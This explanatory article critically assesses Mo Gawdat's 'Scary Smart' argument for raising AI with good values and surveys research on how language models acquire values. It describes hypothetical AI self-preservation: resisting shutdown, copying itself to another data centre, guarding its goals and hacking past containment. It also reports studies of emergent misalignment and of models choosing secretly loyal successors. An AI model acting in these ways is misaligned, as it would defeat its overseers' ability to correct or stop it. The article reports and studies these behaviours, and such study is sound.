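# Mo Gawdat's "Scary Smart" warnings and his call to raise AI with good values

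## Who is Mo Gawdat, and what does "Scary Smart" warn of?

Mo Gawdat (born 1967) is an Egyptian author and former chief business officer of Google X, Google's division for long-shot inventions. In 2021 he published *Scary Smart*, a book for general readers about where AI is heading and what they can do about it. He argues that nobody can stop AI, and that nobody will be able to restrain it once it is far more intelligent than people. He places his hope in raising AI well, much as good parents raise a child, because he believes it takes its values from how people behave. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, an interview on the British podcast *The Diary of a CEO* brought his argument to a mass audience.

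### A business career

In a September 2021 interview with Hugo Rifkind for *The Times*, Gawdat said he studied civil engineering at Ain Shams University in Cairo because his father told him to. He had taught himself to program at 14. His graduation project was a motorway design, with one drawing due each day for 21 days. He handed in nothing for two weeks, then brought a printout of the whole road, which he had produced with code.

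After graduating in 1990, he joined IBM in Egypt as a systems engineer and later moved into sales. He then worked for the computer company NCR in Abu Dhabi, spent seven and a half years at Microsoft, and joined Google in 2007. There he ran the business in emerging markets. In countries such as Bangladesh, this meant helping to build up the internet before anyone could sell anything on it. He moved to Google X in 2013 and left the company in 2018, after 11 years according to AI Directory, or 12 according to him.

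Gawdat was a business executive who wrote code, not an AI researcher. At Google X he worked on connecting inventions with the market, though a good deal of AI and robotics work went on around him. His lack of a research background sometimes shows in how he explains AI. In Diary of CEO's 2023 podcast episode *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, he explained machine learning, at least in its early days, with three programs. A "student" guesses whether a picture contains a cup, a "teacher" grades many such students, and a "maker" keeps the best one and changes it a little. This kind of evolutionary search exists, but the neural networks behind ChatGPT learn differently. An algorithm measures the network's error on a batch of examples, then slightly adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to reduce it.

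In the introduction to *Scary Smart* (German edition, 2022), Gawdat predicts that experts will criticise the book and gives this as his reason for writing it. He thinks specialists look at AI too narrowly and leave out ethics, emotion and compassion. A few lines later, he calls the facts behind his argument irrefutable. His criticism of specialists is a fair defence when he discusses which values a machine ought to have. It helps him less with his claims about engineering, which make up a large part of his case and include how machines learn, how fast they will improve and whether anyone can contain them.

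Gawdat also works in the AI industry himself. *Mo Gawdat* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), a Greek report on a talk in Barcelona in September 2026, describes his AI start-up, Emma.love, which matches people for dates, friendships and business contacts. Gawdat valued it at $100 million before its launch, which he had planned for 1 October.

### The yellow ball

Gawdat traces his change of mind to watching robot arms at Google X. A factory robot repeats one exact movement and fails if the part is slightly out of place. Google wanted arms that could handle whatever was in front of them, so engineers gave them baskets of children's toys to practice on. Gawdat passed the arms on the way to his office and mostly saw them fail. Then one arm picked up a soft yellow ball and held it up to the camera.

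His two best-known tellings differ on what the arms could do three days after the first success. In Rifkind's 2021 version, all the arms could pick up the ball the next day, and two days after that they could pick up anything. On the Diary of a CEO in 2023, Gawdat said the first success came on a Friday after lunch and that by Monday morning every arm was picking up every yellow ball.

Both times, he drew the lesson that the machines had managed within weeks what takes a child two years, without anyone telling them how to do it. He told Rifkind they were "very, very fast children". In 2023 he added that this was the moment he decided to leave.

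Google did publish work of this kind. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) collected about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months, using between 6 and 14 robotic arms at a time. Their neural network used a camera image to estimate how likely a possible gripper movement was to end in a successful grasp. The robot compared many candidate movements, followed the most promising one, and used new images to correct itself several times a second.

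Gawdat's story is more believable because all the arms ran on the same network, so anything it learned turned up in every arm at once. Levine (2016) explains in *Deep Learning for Robots*, Google's public account of the project, that engineers trained the network each day on the latest attempts from all the arms and ran it on the robots the next day. (The paper itself reports only four updates over the whole period.) Google also made the comparison with children. Levine notes that a child grasps objects reliably after one year and needs about four for more precise grips.

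The sudden leap is harder to reconcile with the data. Even with random movements, the arms in the study by Levine and colleagues succeeded on 10 to 30 percent of attempts, so they did not go through a long period of failure before picking up a first ball. They improved steadily with more practice. A network trained on roughly the first eighth of the data failed on 47.5 percent of its first 30 grasps of unfamiliar objects. The failure rate fell to 36.7 percent with a quarter of the data, 25 percent with half, and 17.5 percent with all of it. That was a good result for 2016, but the arms were still some way from being able to pick up every object.

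No source says that these were the arms Gawdat saw. Levine thanks colleagues at X but does not mention him, and Google had other grasping projects. A later version of *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* adds a second experiment, with 8 robots and over 900,000 attempts. Google Research's *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* describes 7 robots working over four months, starting with a hand-designed method that already succeeded 15 to 30 percent of the time. Gawdat may have watched an earlier trial that nobody wrote up, but more likely he remembers a gradual process as having happened in one weekend.

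A more important detail for Gawdat's argument is that the arms in the 2016 study learned from their own attempts and observed a bin, not people. The robots scored each attempt themselves, by checking whether the gripper had closed on something and by comparing pictures of the bin before and after a drop. People switched the system on and changed the objects. Yet Gawdat asked Rifkind, "And they're observing us?", moving straight from the arms to the bad example that people set.

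### Two people by a fire

*Scary Smart* opens in 2055, 99 years after the summer workshop at Dartmouth College where AI research began. The reader and a frail, elderly Gawdat sit by a campfire in the middle of nowhere, and he tells the story of AI's rise. He doesn't explain why they are there until the end of the book. They may be hiding from the machines, or the machines may have freed them from work and left them time to enjoy nature and each other's company. He says he does not yet know which, because it depends on what people do in the ten years after reading the book.

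Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, unlike older systems that did one thing, such as playing chess. Gawdat's use of the term has varied. On the Diary of a CEO, he set a much higher standard, describing AGI as many specialised networks joining into one or several brains, each "massively more intelligent than humans". Βλαχάκης reports that by the 2026 Barcelona talk, Gawdat thought that talk of AGI mainly served company valuations and that waiting for it was the biggest mistake anyone could make, since a machine need only outdo the average colleague to change most work.

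Gawdat uses "singularity" to mean the point at which machines become so much smarter than people that nobody can predict what follows. He borrows the term from physics and compares this point to the edge of a black hole, beyond which we cannot be sure that the known laws still apply. He therefore faults both those who promise utopia and those who are certain of doom. This view is in tension with other passages in the book's introduction, where he is confident that such machines will protect their own existence, gather resources, and be conscious, emotional and ethical.

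Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims and respect the values that people intend. Gawdat introduces the problem with a remark he attributes to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that the danger is less a machine's intelligence than the fact that we have no way to make sure it has our best interests in mind. The podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, replied that China's best interests are not America's, and Gawdat agreed that this had been his fear.

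### The three inevitables

The warning itself has three premises, which Gawdat calls the three inevitables: AI will happen, it will outsmart us, and mistakes will happen.

His reason for thinking that AI will happen has little to do with technology. Rivals cannot trust one another to stop. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after a standard puzzle in game theory. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Whatever one suspect does, the other gains by testifying, so both testify, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. Put two AI companies in the cells and let the numbers stand for how much one company likes each outcome, 4 being best:

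| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives the higher score in either column. The rival faces the same table, so both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if neither raced.

Gawdat gave the then-recent example of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Elon Musk and many others had signed in the spring of 2023. He paraphrased the answer of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that a company that stops while others carry on is finished. Gawdat added that Meta might continue in secret even if someone forced it to stop, and that nobody can speak for the 14-year-old writing code in a garage.

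This explains well why no company stops alone. But "inevitable" would be accurate only if nobody could change the numbers in the table, and governments change such numbers whenever they fine, license or inspect companies. His point about secret work is stronger, because a pause that nobody can verify leaves the numbers as they were. But in the same interview he asks governments to tax AI-powered businesses at 98 percent, partly to slow them down, which makes sense only if policy can affect the race. His argument supports the claim that somebody will build very capable AI, but leaves open how fast and on what terms.

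Gawdat supports his claim that AI will outsmart us with the idea of accelerating progress, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized. Each generation of technology helps to build the next, so capability grows exponentially, while most people expect it to grow linearly. Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand, and thirty multiply it by about a billion. Gawdat expects machines to be about a billion times smarter than the smartest human by the middle of the century, when a person's intelligence would compare to a machine's as a housefly's does to Einstein's. He also argues that machines can share what they learn. A driver who has an accident is the only one who learns from it, but all self-driving cars, including those not yet built, can learn from one car's mistake.

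The direction of this argument is sounder than its arithmetic. Computing power comes in units that can double, but intelligence has no agreed unit, so "a billion times smarter" has no definite meaning. On the Diary of a CEO, Gawdat gave ChatGPT an IQ of 155, supposed that the next version would be ten times smarter, and arrived at an IQ of 1,600. IQ ranks people against other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 1,600 would lie a hundred standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare with. His conclusion can hold without the number, because a machine only has to be clearly better than people at the things that matter, such as research, persuasion or breaking into computers.

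The last of these is directly relevant to control. Some people propose to contain AI with firewalls, laws, sealed-off computers or limits on its power supply. Gawdat calls such plans well meant, but argues that the cleverest hacker in the room always finds a way around them and will soon be a machine.

Gawdat's third premise, that mistakes will happen, covers both people who use AI badly and systems that do their jobs by poor standards. He told Bartlett that machines could turn on their makers, as they do in films, but that other dangers were much nearer. He told Rifkind that the four top uses of AI were selling, gambling, spying and killing, and complained to Bartlett that the people who write the code aren't held accountable for its effects. In the book, he imagines that the software that decides where Google stores videos, which aims to save cost and energy, might one day conclude without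 any malice that viewers in poorer countries of the Middle East are not worth serving. A machine ordered to stop global warming might similarly conclude that people are the problem.

Job losses belong under the same heading. In 2023, Gawdat said that workers would first lose their jobs to people using AI, because one person who has learned the tools can do the work of ten who have not. Later, the employer may not need any of them. When the conversation turned to songs that imitated the rapper Drake's voice, Gawdat restated his third inevitable as a question: "what does life look like when you no longer need Drake?"

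### From the book to the podcast

According to Βλαχάκης, Gawdat said in Barcelona that no media outlet wanted to hear about AI in 2021, when the book came out, or in 2022, and that ChatGPT changed everything. He exaggerates a little. *The Times* ran a long interview with him in September 2021, and the magazine of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology reviewed the book that October.

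Rifkind came away "half-convinced". He accepted the threat but doubted the remedy. Gawdat had already said that the few thousand people who direct AI, from advertisers to generals, would not change course, so Rifkind asked why changing everybody else would be any easier. "It's not," Gawdat answered. "But it is the only way." Gawdat thus conceded the objection, giving a reason to try but none to expect success.

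The podcast episode came out on 1 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT and within weeks of the news that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google. Bartlett billed it as an emergency episode and said in an opening disclaimer that it was probably the most important he had ever recorded. When he asked whether this was an emergency, Gawdat said "I don't like the word" and called it "an urgency" instead. He thought panic would repeat the mistakes of the Covid pandemic. He was still gloomier than in the book, and compared the moment to a misplaced block in Tetris, after which play goes on but the end is in sight. He thought the mistake was putting AI on the open internet, teaching it to code and letting agents work with it before anyone knew how to make sure it would act in people's interests.

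He has continued to give talks and interviews since. Temerkhan (2026) reported in *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI* that he spoke mostly about abundance and schooling at a summit in Baku that ended on 1 December 2026. He wants teachers to set some tasks that forbid AI and others that allow any tool but are very hard, even problems that nobody has ever solved.

His documentary has reached cinemas ahead of his next book, *Alive*. Coyote PR's *Chasing Utopia* (2026) gives 15 May 2026 as the film's opening date in Britain, so when he promised in Barcelona that it would be released by the end of the year, he presumably meant a wider release. He wrote *Alive* with "Trixie", an AI character he made from several language models and, according to the e-book listing for *Alive* (2027), treats as an equal. A British bookshop at first listed *Alive* (2026) for 15 October 2026, but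 the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln now dates the hardback of *Alive* (2027) to 25 February 2027. The subtitle has also changed, from "A Human's Guide to Living in the World of AI" to "A Human's Survival Guide in the Age of AI".

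## How does Gawdat think people can raise AI with good values?

Gawdat's remedy is a parenting argument: AI learns its values from human conduct, so people who behave well will raise good AI. *Scary Smart* sums up the case in a diagram whose parts come in threes. Bradley Wogsland, a software developer, went through it in his August 2023 review of the book:

| Part of the diagram | Contents |
|---|---|
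| Inevitables | AI will happen; it will outsmart us; mistakes will happen |
| Instincts of AI | Self-preservation; gathering resources; creative problem solving |
| Qualities of AI | Consciousness; emotions; ethics |
| Pivotal facts | We can never control AI, but we can raise it; time is short; ordinary people, not developers, are in charge |
| Things to do | Welcome the kind machines; teach them; love them |

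The instincts give a cleverer machine both a motive and a means to escape control, because it will want to keep running, gather what it needs and find solutions nobody thought of. Gawdat thinks raising it could work because a being with awareness, feelings and a sense of right and wrong can respond to a good example. Time is short because AI is still in its infancy. On the Diary of a CEO in 2023, he said that the way people chat with AI today will form its ethics, though not its intelligence. If AI learns from everyone, everyone is responsible for those ethics.

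Some of Gawdat's requests are very small. According to Wogsland, he tells readers of the book to thank Google Maps and Siri. Gawdat also wants people to treat each other better on social media. He told Rifkind that a single tweet by Donald Trump sets off 30,000 pieces of hate speech there. Wogsland found the call to love AI the most Orwellian part of the book. It reminded him of the end of *1984*, where a broken man looks at a poster of Big Brother and decides he loves him.

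### Superman's foster parents

Gawdat likes to illustrate the argument with Superman. A child with enormous powers lands on Earth, his foster parents tell him to protect and serve, and he becomes a hero. If they had told him to rob banks and kill the enemy, he would have become a supervillain, and it would have been their fault. Gawdat thinks people are now giving AI the second kind of instruction. He added that his own son and daughter were born "a blank canvas" and became whatever their parents told them to become.

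Few parents would recognise this description, because children already have temperaments of their own when their parents influence them. It also differs from what Gawdat had told Rifkind two years earlier, when he said that his daughter was a difficult teenager and that his son's lack of interest in success had angered him.

The Superman story also conflicts with the claim that ordinary people are in charge. Superman's two foster parents decide what to tell him. Their closest counterpart in AI is the company that trains a model, while the public is more like the neighbours. Gawdat partly admits this on the podcast when he tells developers to write ethical code or leave, because that advice would matter little if developers were not in charge.

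Wogsland, a father of four, likes the parenting idea but calls the analogy naive. He asks why a child with vastly more power than its parents wouldn't turn out like the boy in *Brightburn*, a 2019 horror film that retells the Superman story with kind foster parents and a murderous child. He also thinks Gawdat badly underestimates how much AI will compete with people for resources. Human children depend on their parents for many years, and afterwards they live among adults who can stop them if they turn violent. An AI far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't depend on people in this way, and they couldn't stop it.

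Gawdat expects some rebellion. A summary of one of his webcasts by Walker & Dunlop, an American property finance company, describes three stages of machine intelligence, including a middle "teenage era" when machines resent people for still trying to control them. He trusts they will grow out of it. Parents can expect this of teenagers because they have seen others grow up, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligent machine do so.

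### Does AI have feelings?

On the podcast in 2023, Gawdat defined a sentient being as one that engages in life with free will and awareness, and whose life has a beginning and an end. He said AI is "sentient in every possible way" by this standard. He sounded less certain when he returned to the podcast in August 2025, where he spoke of all living beings, "including AI if it ever becomes alive" (The Singju Post's transcript, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!*, 2025).

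Gawdat also bases his case for machine emotions on definitions. He describes fear as an equation, the judgement that a moment in the future is less safe than this one. A pufferfish reacts to that judgement by puffing up, and a person by fighting or running away. A machine that saw a tidal wave heading for its data center might copy its code to another one. Gawdat said the machines of 2023 could not yet do this but would very soon. He expects AI to have more emotions than people. He reasons that people can feel optimism and pessimism because, unlike pufferfish, they can imagine the future, and that a more capable mind may have feelings we cannot imagine.

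The equation leaves out the feeling of fear. People can judge that the future is less safe without feeling afraid, as when they calmly buy flood insurance, and someone with a fear of heights may tremble behind a railing they know is solid. But Gawdat is right that the judgement can lead to self-protection with or without the feeling, and an AI that copies itself to avoid being switched off is a problem either way.

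Rifkind suggested to Gawdat that AI would never have emotions, feel pleasure or play. Gawdat answered that AI was the world champion at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and at Atari games, which is evidence of skill but not of pleasure. He then said that trees are conscious and so is a pebble: "It is conscious of gravity." Rifkind objected that a pebble only falls, without knowing it. If responding to gravity is enough, then everything is conscious, including things that cannot be taught, so AI's consciousness would not show whether it can learn to be kind.

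Rifkind then decided that the question hardly mattered, because AI will act as if it were conscious. He is right about the teaching half of the argument, which only requires that what people do now affects how AI behaves later. A system could learn to protect people without feeling anything. But Gawdat also wants us to love the machines and, in Rifkind's summary, hope they love us back. This works only if a machine responds to affection with loyalty, as a child does, whether or not it feels any. Gawdat's only reason for expecting this is his claim that AI has emotions. He also thinks it is wrong in itself to make an innocent being sell, spy and kill, but that objection applies only if AI is a being that can be wronged.

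### Do cleverer minds behave better?

Gawdat's other reason for hope is that he thinks enough intelligence leads to ethical behavior, regardless of upbringing. He pictures the relationship between intelligence and ethics as a curve. At first, people behave better as they become more intelligent. Then some clever people discover that they can gain by cutting corners. The cleverest people see that acting ethically benefits them, and Gawdat expects AI to continue in that direction.

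Gawdat's "fourth inevitable" rests on the idea that a very intelligent being will prefer creating abundance to fighting over scarce things. He says that you or I would protect a village from a tiger by killing it, whereas life itself would create lots of gazelles on the far side of the village, many of them weak, and the tiger would go there to eat. In 2025 he added a justification from physics, the "minimum energy principle". Intelligence brings order to chaos, he argued, and the more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes in doing so. Killing a million people wastes energy, explosives, money and people, so a superintelligent AI would not want to do it. He concluded that AI will "by definition" have our best interest in mind. He still held a similar view at the Baku summit, where, Temerkhan reported, he said that AI could replace an economy in which people and countries compete for limited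 resources.

The tiger story is less comforting than it sounds. In the standard mathematical model of predators and prey, gazelles that breed faster feed more tigers, but the average number of gazelles stays the same. The plan in the story also relies on the tiger eating the weak gazelles. An AI that reasoned as Gawdat thinks life does might preserve humanity as a species without caring much about any particular person. When Bartlett suggested that an efficient AI would not want people making demands on health services, Gawdat agreed and added that it would not let them fly back and forth between London and California either.

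The main objection to the fourth inevitable is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at working out how to reach a goal. A machine could have superb skill at this and still have only the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. An efficient mind avoids waste, but its goal determines what counts as waste. Under the paperclip goal, a forest or a city is wasted unless it is being turned into paperclips.

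Gawdat came up with similar cases in 2023. In one, an AI finds that oxygen is rusting its circuits and starts removing it from the air. In another, an AI wants New York City for its data centers and gets rid of the residents as pests. He put the probability of both at zero, at least for the next 50 to 100 years, because he expects people to do worse things with AI first. That argument is about which disaster comes first, and it gives no reason to think that a highly intelligent machine would find these plans stupid.

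Gawdat also conceded on the podcast that some intelligent people don't care about others, which he attributed to their values, not their intelligence. This is very close to Bostrom's point. And if clever people benefit from behaving ethically, it is largely because others can reward them, punish them or refuse to deal with them. A machine as much more intelligent than us as Gawdat expects would have little to gain from our goodwill or fear from our anger, so ethical behavior could decline again at the level of intelligence where his argument depends on it continuing to improve.

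Some philosophers would defend Gawdat because they believe there are moral truths that a good enough mind would discover and be moved by. A second defence is that Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely, and an AI that learned from human writing might well end up with fairly human goals. But this defence supports the parenting argument, not the fourth inevitable. The two are in tension, because nobody would need to raise AI if great intelligence brought goodness with it.

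By 2025, at least, Gawdat expected a bad period in which superintelligent AI takes orders from stupid leaders, followed by a better one in which AI makes the decisions. Upbringing would matter most before AI takes over those decisions. He could be right, but the good outcome still depends on the fourth inevitable, the weaker of his two reasons for hope.

### The same instincts, a darker conclusion

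Two of the instincts in Gawdat's diagram also appear in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If someone switches it off, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to resist. More computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to get more, even by breaking into other machines. These drives follow from having a goal and planning well, so nobody has to program them or give the robot feelings. Omohundro concluded that even a chess robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions, whereas Gawdat relies on the machine's own ethics to keep its instincts in check.

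Omohundro also listed a drive that is not among Gawdat's three, which is that a system will try to keep its goals from changing. A chess robot that let someone change its goal to winning at draughts would win fewer games of chess. If this is right, an AI with good values would keep them, and one with bad values would resist attempts to teach it better ones. This gives Gawdat a better reason for hurry than the one he offers, because people can shape a machine's values only while it is too weak or too indifferent to protect them.

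Geoffrey Hinton starts from the same drives but makes AI the parent instead of the child. In a speech at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), he said that smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He therefore wanted companies to give their models "maternal instincts". The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, according to Fortune (2025).

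Hinton's proposal accounts for power better than Gawdat's. Gawdat hopes that a much stronger child will go on caring for its weak parents. Hinton chose a bond in which the strong one already looks after the weak one, and he made the companies that build AI responsible for creating it, rather than the public. But maternal care evolved over millions of years, and nobody knows how to build a dependable equivalent into software. Hinton does not think today's systems have it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, September 2026) quotes him as saying that these systems' main concern is to achieve whatever goal they are given, not our well-being.

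It is also unclear whether the instinct would last. In 2025 Hinton argued that most caring AIs would not want to lose it, because they would not want us to die. This applies Omohundro's point about goals to a good goal. By October 2026 Hinton seemed less confident. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), citing the Spanish news agency EFE, reported that he still urged developers to build in a lasting concern for people but questioned whether it could endure in systems that can change their own code.

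### How many good parents would it take?

Gawdat told Rifkind in 2021 that changing billions of people would be no easier than changing the few thousand who direct AI, but that it was the only way. On the podcast in 2023, he asked for far fewer people. "My calculation is 1% of us," he said, which would be about 80 million people, though he did not explain how he reached that figure.

It is hard to reconstruct an argument for Gawdat's figure of 1 percent, or 80 million people. If AI gave everyone's conduct equal weight, the other 99 percent would outweigh them. To have as much influence as everyone else combined, each of the 80 million would have to count 99 times as much as another person. This is conceivable online, where a small minority often writes most of the posts. But Gawdat complains that the worst people already get most of the attention there, so the 80 million would have to attract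 more attention in addition to being kinder.

Gawdat suggested that good examples have an advantage, since machines that learn from a good parent "will very quickly disobey the bad parent". But a machine must be able to tell which parent is good before it can do that, and this is what the good parent was supposed to teach it. He made a more promising point when he said that mass killings now happen about once a week in America, but nearly everyone who hears of one disapproves. An AI that learned from what people approve of rather than what they do would already have plenty of good material without a special 1 percent, though developers would have to make it learn that way.

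Besides urging people to behave well, Gawdat asks investors to back ethical AI and governments to tax AI. In 2025 he also called for rules requiring labels on AI-generated videos. By then he no longer believed people could avoid a bad period altogether, but he still asked them to "magnify ethics" so that AI learns what it is like to be human. He described his dating start-up as a way to show AI that people care about love.

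Rifkind's objection is weaker against small habits than against a worldwide change of heart. A company that slows down may lose its market, but being polite to a chatbot takes only a few seconds, so millions of people might do that before a few thousand slow down their companies. But their politeness can only improve AI if it reaches the process that forms a model's values.

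## Do AI systems learn values from people in the way Gawdat says?

Gawdat claims that AI will build its ethics from the way people chat with it. On the Diary of a CEO in 2023, he explained that AI copies a role model: "If we bash each other, they learn to bash us." For this to be true, a person's behavior in a chat has to change the model itself, and the change has to last through everything the developers do afterwards.

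### One rude message

Suppose someone types "You useless machine, you got it wrong again" into a chatbot. The software splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and places them after the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. The model calculates a likely next token, adds it, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The insult can affect the reply because it is part of the text the model is continuing, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

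Some chatbots save notes about a user and use them in later conversations, so a habitually rude person may end up with a slightly different assistant, but other people's assistants stay the same. Gawdat seemed to mean something other than these notes when he told Bartlett that we have no idea what all the instances of AI around the world "are learning right now." The instances of a chatbot are copies of one fixed model, which doesn't change until the company trains it again.

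The message could still be used to train a later version if the provider's terms and the user's settings allow it. ChatGPT users have been able to keep their conversations out of training since April 2023, a few weeks before Gawdat's interview, and Anthropic began asking users of its consumer apps in 2025 whether to allow training on their chats. Contracts with businesses usually rule out such use. Before training, the company also filters out spam, private details and much of the abuse, so the message may be removed then.

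Even if an insult gets into the training data, it may not teach what Gawdat fears. Developers who train a model on conversations often score it only on the assistant's replies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used this method in its experiments. The model then learns from the reply, with the insult only as context, so a rude message followed by a patient answer teaches patience. One insult also counts for very little, since 20 tokens make up one part in 25 billion of a 500-billion-token training set, which is small by today's standards.

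Ratings give users more influence. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter people too much, and explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had helped to change the model's behavior by rewarding what pleased them rather than by setting an example. OpenAI had decided how much their ratings would count, and it reversed the change within days.

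Gawdat's example in *Scary Smart* is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay picked up language from the people who talked to it. Users fed it racist and sexist lines, sometimes just by telling it to repeat after them, and Microsoft took it down within a day. This is close to the process Gawdat describes, but it happened because Microsoft let strangers' messages shape Tay's behavior with too little checking. ChatGPT and its main rivals don't work that way.

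Recommendation systems, which Gawdat also complained about on the podcast, do keep learning from the public, because clicks and viewing times affect what they show next. His argument therefore fits Instagram better than ChatGPT. Even on Instagram, though, the software learns what holds people's attention, which may be very different from what they approve of.

### From a library to a character

Human behavior has a much larger influence through pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Developers give a network an enormous amount of mostly human-written text and train it to predict each next token. To predict angry forum posts and letters of apology, the model has to learn how people express anger and how they apologize. A freshly pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of a nurse or a swindler, depending on how the text begins. This makes it less selective than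 Gawdat's description of ChatGPT, which he said "repeats what the best of all humans said".

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant with a fairly steady character. Developers train the model on sample conversations, then on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers control all of post-training, so Gawdat's argument depends on how much of pretraining's influence remains afterward.

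Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by comparing four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The versions differed in what they read about AI. For two of them, the researchers added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs facing a hard choice behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with one good and one bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training:

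| What the model read about AI | Dilemmas that the invented documents covered | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for Gawdat's view. What people write about AI made the model behave worse, though no one intended it to. The filter removed general discussion of AI and passages about evil machines such as HAL 9000, so it would probably have removed *Scary Smart* too. The effect of good examples also lasted through post-training. After all four versions had received the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on text about good AI made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version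 trained on ordinary text.

Bad examples had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train away once a model has learned a clear representation of it. Their study used small models, tested them with multiple-choice questions instead of having them act in the world, and left out several post-training methods that leading companies use.

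The 1 percent share of good stories resembles Gawdat's claim that 1 percent of people would be enough. One percent of 500 billion tokens is 5 billion, which 80 million people, about 1 percent of the world's population, could supply by writing only about fifty words each. But they would have to write about AI behaving well, and every word would have to get into the training data. The experiment didn't test whether kindness between people has a similar effect. It also didn't need the public, because other AI models wrote the nearly 15 million invented documents. A company can get most of the benefit cheaply by adding such documents only in the last 1 percent of the model's initial training. After post-training, a model trained this way made bad choices 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the documents were used throughout.

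### How a bad example spreads

Language models trained to behave badly in one narrow task can start behaving badly in others, much as parents worry that a child who gets used to cheating at one thing will become dishonest in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with hidden security holes. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the requests in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The models had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would give a person unsafe code without a warning.

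Vetter and colleagues reproduced this result in four openly available models. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than half a percent after training on good advice in the same fields.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. Training on bad advice strengthened patterns of internal activity linked to sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" AI characters. When the researchers boosted one such pattern in a well-behaved model, 62 percent of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. It looks as though the models had learned bad characters from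 human writing, and a small amount of later training brought them out.

This fits Gawdat's view that AI learns our worst traits from us, but a further test complicates it. Although training models on the villain stories themselves did not reliably make them misaligned, training them on the same content did when another AI had rewritten it as questions and answers. The form of the text or its machine-written phrasing mattered. Ordinary nastiness online may do less damage than a few thousand examples of an assistant giving bad advice, and developers choose the examples of assistant behavior that they train on.

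The effect also varies from model to model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which repeated the insecure-code training, lists seven models with 4 to 120 billion weights that did not show it. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), further training on a small amount of harmless data can reverse the effect, even if the data has nothing to do with ethics. However, Tice and colleagues found that early training on their stories of good AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

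### The last lessons count most

Gawdat says that ordinary people, not developers, are in charge of AI's values. But developers write down the values they want their models to have. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for its model Claude, which describes the character the company hopes Claude will have and explains why. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and then the wishes of ordinary users.

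Such documents can shape a model directly. In constitutional AI, a model drafts an answer, criticizes it against written principles and rewrites it, and developers train on the rewritten version. A model can then use the principles to choose the better of two answers. Anthropic's habit of giving reasons is fairly close to what Gawdat means by good parenting, although a company is doing the parenting.

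Written principles do not guarantee good behavior either. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. Before post-training, the model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, even when this costs more. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit, that figure fell to 13 percent.

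Both versions of the model could describe the charter, and their answers were about equally approving, so asking a model about its values would not have revealed the change. The model also followed rules it had only read about less reliably than rules it had practiced. In another test, the final examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. One model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a version that had never read the charter.

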